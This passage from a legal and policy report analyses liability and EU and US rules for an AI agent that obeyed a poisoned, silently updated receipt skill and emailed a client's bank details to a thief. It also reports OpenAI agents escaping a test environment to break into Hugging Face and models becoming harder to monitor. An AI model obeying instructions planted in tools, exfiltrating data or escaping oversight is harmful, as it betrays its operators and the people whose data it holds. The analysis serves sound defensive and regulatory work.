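The firm's best defence is that it took reasonable care. The bookkeeper read the skill before approving it, and a business of ten people can hardly inspect every update. This defence would be much weaker if the firm had turned off a setting in the agent that required approval for new versions. The firm's liability in contract depends on whether it promised to keep the details safe or only to take reasonable steps to do so. Product liability is unlikely to apply, because the firm used the agent and did not make it.

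### The agent developer

The client could argue that the developer designed the agent carelessly by letting a skill change without approval and access files it didn't need. Researchers have warned publicly about such changes since 2025, so the developer could hardly claim that the theft was unforeseeable. A developer that had rejected reports of these flaws would have an even weaker defense.

The developer would reply that the firm chose the skill and gave the agent access, and that a criminal caused the loss. The developer also made no promise to the client. The firm could try to recover its own losses under its contract with the developer, but software licences often limit or exclude such claims.

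If the skill had erased an individual's photographs, the new directive could make the developer liable in two ways. One is that the developer could be liable for the skill itself. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't become responsible for another company's component just by making it possible to install or by recommending certain brands, but it can be responsible if it presents the component as part of the product. The recitals give the example of a smart television advertised with a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. An agent advertised with a receipt-reading skill might be treated the same way.

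Alternatively, the developer could be liable for a defect in the agent. An agent is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A criminal's use of the defect doesn't reduce the developer's liability, and the developer can't exclude that liability in its terms. However, the existence of a safer product doesn't by itself make an agent defective, so the injured person would need more than a test showing that another agent resists attacks better.

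### The model developer

The client could claim that the model should have refused to send private data to a stranger, especially since some models resist such attacks far better than others. The model's developer would reply that the model followed instructions from a skill the firm had approved, and that the agent developer decided which text reached the model and which actions needed confirmation. The model's developer probably has no contract with the client.

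Under the directive, the model could count as a component of the agent. The model's developer could then be liable for a defect in the model, unless the defect was due to the design of the agent built around it.

The client would also find it hard to prove that a safer model would have refused, because the same model can respond differently to the same text. The directive makes this easier for people with eligible claims. If proof is excessively difficult and a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it, although the developer may rebut the presumption. The injured person doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. A court must also presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence or the product lacks legally required logging. This gives developers a reason to keep the records needed for tracing.

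### The skill's author

The case against the author is the strongest on its merits because the author stole the details deliberately, so the client wouldn't need to rely on negligence. An author who supplied the skill commercially also couldn't avoid product liability by showing that it was safe when first published, because that defence doesn't apply to defects caused by updates within the manufacturer's control.

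In practice, the client may never learn the author's name, or may find that the author lives abroad or has no money. The author's best legal defence is that someone hijacked the account and uploaded the harmful version. The dispute would then be about whether the author had protected the account properly.

### The registry and the services

The client could sue the registry for negligence if it kept offering the harmful version after someone reported it, or carelessly told users that the skill was safe. The registry would point to its terms and warnings, such as ClawHub's statement that its audits are not a guarantee. In the United States, it might also invoke Section 230, the law that protects websites from many claims over other people's content, although that law less clearly applies to harmful code than to ordinary posts.

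If the directive covers the damage and no responsible company in the EU can be found, an injured person can ask a registry that acts as a commercial distributor to name one or to identify its own supplier. If the registry fails to do so within a month, it can become liable itself. Online marketplaces that only connect buyers and sellers face this liability only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or someone under its control, supplied the product. A commercial registry that knows its publishers only by their usernames therefore risks becoming liable.

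The email provider has a good defence, because it carried an ordinary message from an account with valid credentials. The August ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated the user as the one accessing a website, and the provider could use similar reasoning to argue that the firm sent the message. The client's own bank, by contrast, has a contract with the client, and in many countries it must refund most payments the customer did not authorise. If it refunds the $3,000, it may try to recover the money from the firm.

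### California's case against OpenAI

A California lawsuit may help show when a developer is responsible for its agents' actions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance, which in Californian law is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

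According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state's complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the state as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

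OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also said that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The reply could help OpenAI if its precautions were as good as those of other labs. But the claim that every major lab had identified the problem also supports the argument that the harm was foreseeable.

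The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI companies would owe $400,000 together, very little for a company of that size. Counting violations differently could produce a much larger sum, but the orders would probably matter more.

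No court has ruled on the claims. Even if California wins, the ruling would do little to settle whether the developer of the firm's agent is liable. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and designed the test, so it can't shift responsibility to a customer who installed a stranger's tool. California also isn't claiming negligence or product liability, the theories a private victim would most likely use against a developer.

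Florida is using both theories in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case could clarify whether courts will treat an AI system as a product, but it concerns ChatGPT's dangers to its users, not an agent that harmed someone else.

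## What do governments and standards bodies require?

A lawsuit might compensate the firm's client after the theft, but regulation is meant to prevent such thefts or at least expose them quickly. Two EU laws contain most of the binding duties that matter for agents and their tools. The AI Act covers AI models and the systems built on them, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. Legislators didn't write either law with agents in mind. In the United States, the federal measures aimed specifically at agents are voluntary.

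Developers of the most capable models have the heaviest duties, while people who give tools away and the registries that list them have the lightest. Among the duties already in force, the firm's duty to protect its clients' data is the most likely to have prevented the theft. The table gives each party's position as of 5 December 2026. All the binding duties in it come from EU law.

| Party | Binding now | Binding later | Voluntary or proposed |
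|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Manage the risks of the most capable models | No new duty scheduled | US practices for incidents in training and testing |
| Agent developer | Tell people they are dealing with AI; report exploited flaws and severe incidents in commercial products | Secure design of commercial products (11 December 2027); high-risk rules (2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | US security guidelines, in preparation |
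| Operator | Protect personal data and report breaches | Oversee high-risk systems (same dates) | US identity principles; Singapore's framework; a proposed register of agents |
| Tool author | Report flaws and incidents, if the tool is commercial | Secure design, if the tool is commercial (11 December 2027) | OWASP's list; the MCP specification |
| Registry | Handle reports of illegal content | Light security duties for some organisations that support open-source software (11 December 2027) | Registries' own rules |
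| Service | Manage security risks, if it is a medium-sized or large cloud provider | No new duty scheduled | The Web Bot Auth draft |

### Model developers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

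Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, have extra duties to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, including risks from their use in agents. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it belongs in this group.

On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

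*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) objects that the Act requires only model developers to deal with misuse, while agent developers have just general cybersecurity duties. A model developer is often well placed to spot misuse, but it doesn't decide which skills an agent may load or whether those skills can change without approval.

American model developers also have voluntary guidance from three federal agencies: NIST, which develops technical standards, CISA, which works on cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency (NSA). In October 2026 the three agencies published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test agents. They recommend narrow permissions, lists of allowed network addresses and a way to shut an agent down quickly. They also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit any mistake in these controls.

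The practices centre on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that instructions from an attacker count as instructions. An unauthorised payment would therefore qualify if the agent made it on its own initiative, but generally not if the agent was obeying a poisoned skill. The distinction is useful for studying how models behave, but it means that the receipt skill's theft falls under the ordinary rules on cybersecurity incidents.

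### Agent developers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to design agents so that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, points out in *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* that this rule does not cover an agent communicating only with another machine. The firm's agent can probably fill in the expense website's form without saying it is AI, so the rule does little to help websites recognise agents.

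Stricter requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products like machinery and medical devices. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its developer intends. An agent sold for filing expense claims probably isn't high-risk, but one sold for choosing which employees to promote would be. Adding a human approver or splitting the job among several linked agents wouldn't change that.

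The Act might not require even a high-risk agent to resist poisoned tools. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that it lists attacks such as adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) but does not mention prompt injection. A court could reasonably decide that a prompt injection is an adversarial example, but until one does, developers can't be sure what the Act requires.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) fits the receipt skill better, because it covers ordinary commercial software. It requires a manufacturer to assess security risks under any reasonably foreseeable use and to deal with vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, both to products placed on the EU market from then on and to older products that change substantially.

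The manufacturer must also check third-party components that it builds into its product, including free ones. It might look at a component's history of security updates, search public databases for known flaws or run its own tests. This duty applies to components added during design and development, so it would cover a receipt reader that came with the agent, but probably not one that the firm later installed from a registry.

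One part of the Act is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website. The deadlines are short:

1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem.
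2. It sends a fuller notice within 72 hours, including any steps that users can take to protect themselves.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the national team may tell them itself. The duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. However, Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty starts only when the manufacturer knows of a problem, and that manufacturers needn't search their old products for one.

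In the United States, NIST asked in January 2026 for advice on securing agents against threats such as prompt injection. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. A month later, NIST started an initiative to promote industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, along with research on their security and identity.

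Developers who sell agents in several countries may face conflicting rules. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency requirements could still violate China's requirement to label AI-generated content. China's cyberspace administration has also issued rules specifically for intelligent agents, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026). The same June digest lists an item on AI agent adoption involving government agencies in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Britain has no general AI statute that would bind agent developers.

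### Operators

If the firm is in the EU, its main duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. The requirements are the same whether a person or an agent sent the file. The firm must protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. If data leaks, it must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, for example if their bank details were stolen.

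The AI Act adds little for an operator whose agent is not high-risk. Operators of high-risk systems will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

NIST has written more detailed advice on identity. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on how organisations should identify and authorise agents, and received more than 600 responses. It published ten design principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that expires and that the operator can withdraw. The agent should also be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

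Under these principles, the firm's agent would not log in with the firm's shared password, and it would not have access to the client file while working on receipts. The firm could restrict access to the file on its own, but it could give the agent a separate login only if the expense website allowed it.

Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deploying it, keep people accountable for it, apply technical controls and explain users' responsibilities to them. In October 2025, Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued advice on securing agents, including controls against agents that impersonate others.

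Some lawyers and engineers want governments to go further and register agents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent register that ties each agent to a legal person, and software that checks the agent's legal authority each time it acts. Organisations would admit only registered agents. The register could help the expense website trace an agent to the firm, but like a delegation record, it would not include the skill's author.

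### Tool authors and registries

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially. An author who publishes a free skill and makes no money from it is outside the Act, even if thousands of businesses use the skill.

A free tool can still count as commercial if its author uses it to sell another service, accepts donations that exceed costs with the aim of making a profit, or requires users to hand over personal data. The product liability directive treats personal data in much the same way. If the receipt skill's author openly required users to share their receipts for marketing, the skill could count as commercial. The author would then have to publish a name and contact details, though a criminal could fake them.

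The Act fits two common kinds of tool poorly. It defines software as computer code, so a skill made only of written instructions may not qualify. It covers processing on a manufacturer's own server when a product needs that processing to work, but a remote MCP server that comes with no installed software may not be part of any product.

Registries also have few duties under the Act. Hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as supplying it, and a registry becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. How this applies to a free registry that attracts customers to its owner's paid products is debatable. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content and to deal with the reports promptly, but not to search for such content.

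The Cyber Resilience Act places lighter duties on open-source "stewards", organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. The Agentic AI Foundation could be one. According to the European Commission, stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report serious problems, but regulators can't fine them. These duties, including reporting, start on 11 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

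Industry bodies fill part of the gap with voluntary rules. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, includes tool poisoning in its MCP list as MCP03:2025. The NSA has published a warning about deploying MCP. The protocol's specification, last revised on 28 July 2026, controls the format of messages much more strictly than their safety. A client has to send well-formed requests to work, but it can work without showing users a tool's description.

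Such public warnings can still count against a developer in court.

### Services

The Cyber Resilience Act does not require the expense website to protect itself against agents. The Act covers a website only if the site supports the functions of a product from the same manufacturer. Another EU law, NIS2, requires cloud providers to manage their security risks, but it generally applies only to those with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets. A small company that runs an expense website would usually be exempt.

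No service has a general duty to offer agents a restricted login or to verify their signatures. Web Bot Auth is a draft, and it would remain optional even as a finished standard. The strongest existing duties are on banks and payment companies, which must guard against fraud.

### The altered receipt skill under these rules

Suppose the theft happens in April 2027, the firm and the agent's developer are both in the EU, and the skill is free.

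The firm could have prevented the theft by meeting its duty to protect personal data. Keeping the client file out of the agent's reach would have cost almost nothing, and being too small to review every update would not excuse the firm for giving the agent access to the file.

The Cyber Resilience Act does not yet require the agent's developer to design the agent securely. If the developer placed a new version on the market after 11 December 2027, it would have to consider foreseeable uses, including installing skills, since the agent is built to load them. The Act also requires secure default settings. It doesn't specify how to handle skills that change, so the developer could ask for approval of each new version, confine skills to the files they need, or try to justify doing neither.

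The skill's author would have no duty under the Act, and a thief would ignore one anyway. The registry would not have to examine the new version before offering it.

If the firm found the email in its log, it would have to tell the client, who could warn the bank, perhaps before the $3,000 was gone. But the email went out from the firm's own account in the normal way, so the firm might not learn of the theft until the client complained.

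The developer's duty to report would start once it knew of the theft, if the theft counts as a severe incident. The Act's definition includes events that introduce malicious code into a user's system, but a line of plain English might not count as code. The definition also includes events that harm a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential, which fits the theft better. The developer could reply that its agent worked as designed, much as LangChain did when it closed a report from Shaikh and Montaruli. If regulators accepted that reply, the duty would rarely apply to poisoned tools.

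A report could shorten the campaign by protecting the skill's other users. Anyone, including a security researcher, may report an incident voluntarily, and the national team must pass reports of severe incidents on to the manufacturer. The registry would have to deal with a complaint about the skill. But the rules don't clearly require anyone to find and disable the copies people have already installed.

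If the author lives abroad, the firm's government may also need another country's help. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that international law may oblige states to take care over agents that companies develop or deploy in their territory. No central body enforces that obligation.

### Evidence of compliance and enforcement

The European Commission has started to use its powers over model developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

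Several organisations and researchers urged EU leaders to follow these requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to check developers' claims independently, because the most demanding duties rely on what developers report about themselves. On 16 November, the AI Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing whether to make agents a topic of its future work.

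There is less evidence about the Cyber Resilience Act. The reporting website opened on schedule on 11 September, according to Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026), but many companies may not know they have to use it. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, more than the year before. Greenbone did not run the survey, but it sells security products and so has an interest in alarming its readers. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications isn't due until September 2028, so it may take almost two years to learn whether agent developers are reporting poisoned tools.

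The Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding. Regulators should still follow it for consistency.

### Should more of this be binding?

The best argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones have left nobody responsible for checking, as the vendors' replies to Shaikh and Montaruli showed. The two researchers also cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers, about 41% of which required no authentication. Some of those servers may offer only public information, but the figure suggests that many developers skip basic precautions when nobody requires them.

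Competition can make this worse. A developer whose agent asks for approval of every changed skill may lose customers to one whose agent updates silently. If the law required both agents to ask, asking would not put either developer at a disadvantage.

One argument against early rules is the cost of complying with them. A student who charges €2 for a tool that reads receipts could have to write a risk assessment, prepare technical documents and fix vulnerabilities for five years. Large companies already employ people to do this. Many small authors would probably stop charging or withdraw their tools.

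Rules on agent developers could also harm small authors indirectly. The Act suggests that manufacturers check components by, among other methods, looking for the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Free tools outside the Act don't carry the mark for this purpose. A cautious agent developer might therefore admit only tools from established companies, which would leave large platforms to decide which tools people could use. The Act allows voluntary security certificates for open-source software, and a user or company could pay for one in the author's place, but the certificates would help only if agent developers accepted them.

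Governments also risk requiring ineffective checks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that runs the recommended checks on tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. If a law made such scans compulsory, most of those attacks would still get through, and developers would have proof of compliance to show in court.

These are strong objections to giving every author the same duties or prescribing a particular scanner, but they are much weaker against a few duties for commercial agent developers and large registries. Rules could require these developers to block changed tools until someone approves them, and these registries to tell agents promptly when they withdraw a tool. Neither duty would create paperwork for volunteers. The first would have given the firm a chance to stop the April update, though the bookkeeper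 might have approved it without reading it.

EU countries have limited room to add such requirements themselves, because the Cyber Resilience Act prevents them from setting extra cybersecurity conditions for selling products on matters it already covers. But any organisation may set stricter conditions for the software it buys or uses. A government could therefore start by refusing to buy agents that install a changed skill without asking.
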